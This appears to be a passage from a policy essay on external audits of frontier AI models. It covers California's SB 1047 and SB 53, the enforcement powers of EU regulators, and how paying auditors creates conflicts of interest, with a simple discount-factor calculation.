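An evaluator with legal powers can get access to a company without its trust, but depends on legislators to create those powers and leave them in place. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 only after legislators had dropped an audit requirement from an earlier draft. Both requirements were rejected before auditors had done any audits under them, so the auditors' record did not influence either decision.

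The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or reduce the Commission's fines. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which could threaten the Illinois audits before they begin. An evaluator that relies on a statute has to produce findings that can withstand a legal challenge, and that may make it slower and more careful than METR can be while a company is deciding on a release.

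A regulator must also be willing to use its powers. The Commission might hesitate to withdraw a popular American model during a trade dispute, just as a safety body might hesitate to object to a flagship model. The power to demand documents helps only if the Commission's staff know which ones to ask for, so the Commission still has to build technical skill.

When the law requires an audit but the company picks and pays the auditor, the auditor still has to please the company. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an auditor's expected future fees are worth nine times this year's fee. If a critical report makes the company 50% likely to switch auditors, publishing it costs the auditor 4.5 times this year's fee in expectation. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and the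 companies they audit, and new ways of paying for audits. A single non-renewable term would remove the auditor's reason to protect future fees, but the company could still choose a lenient auditor next time unless someone else made the appointment.
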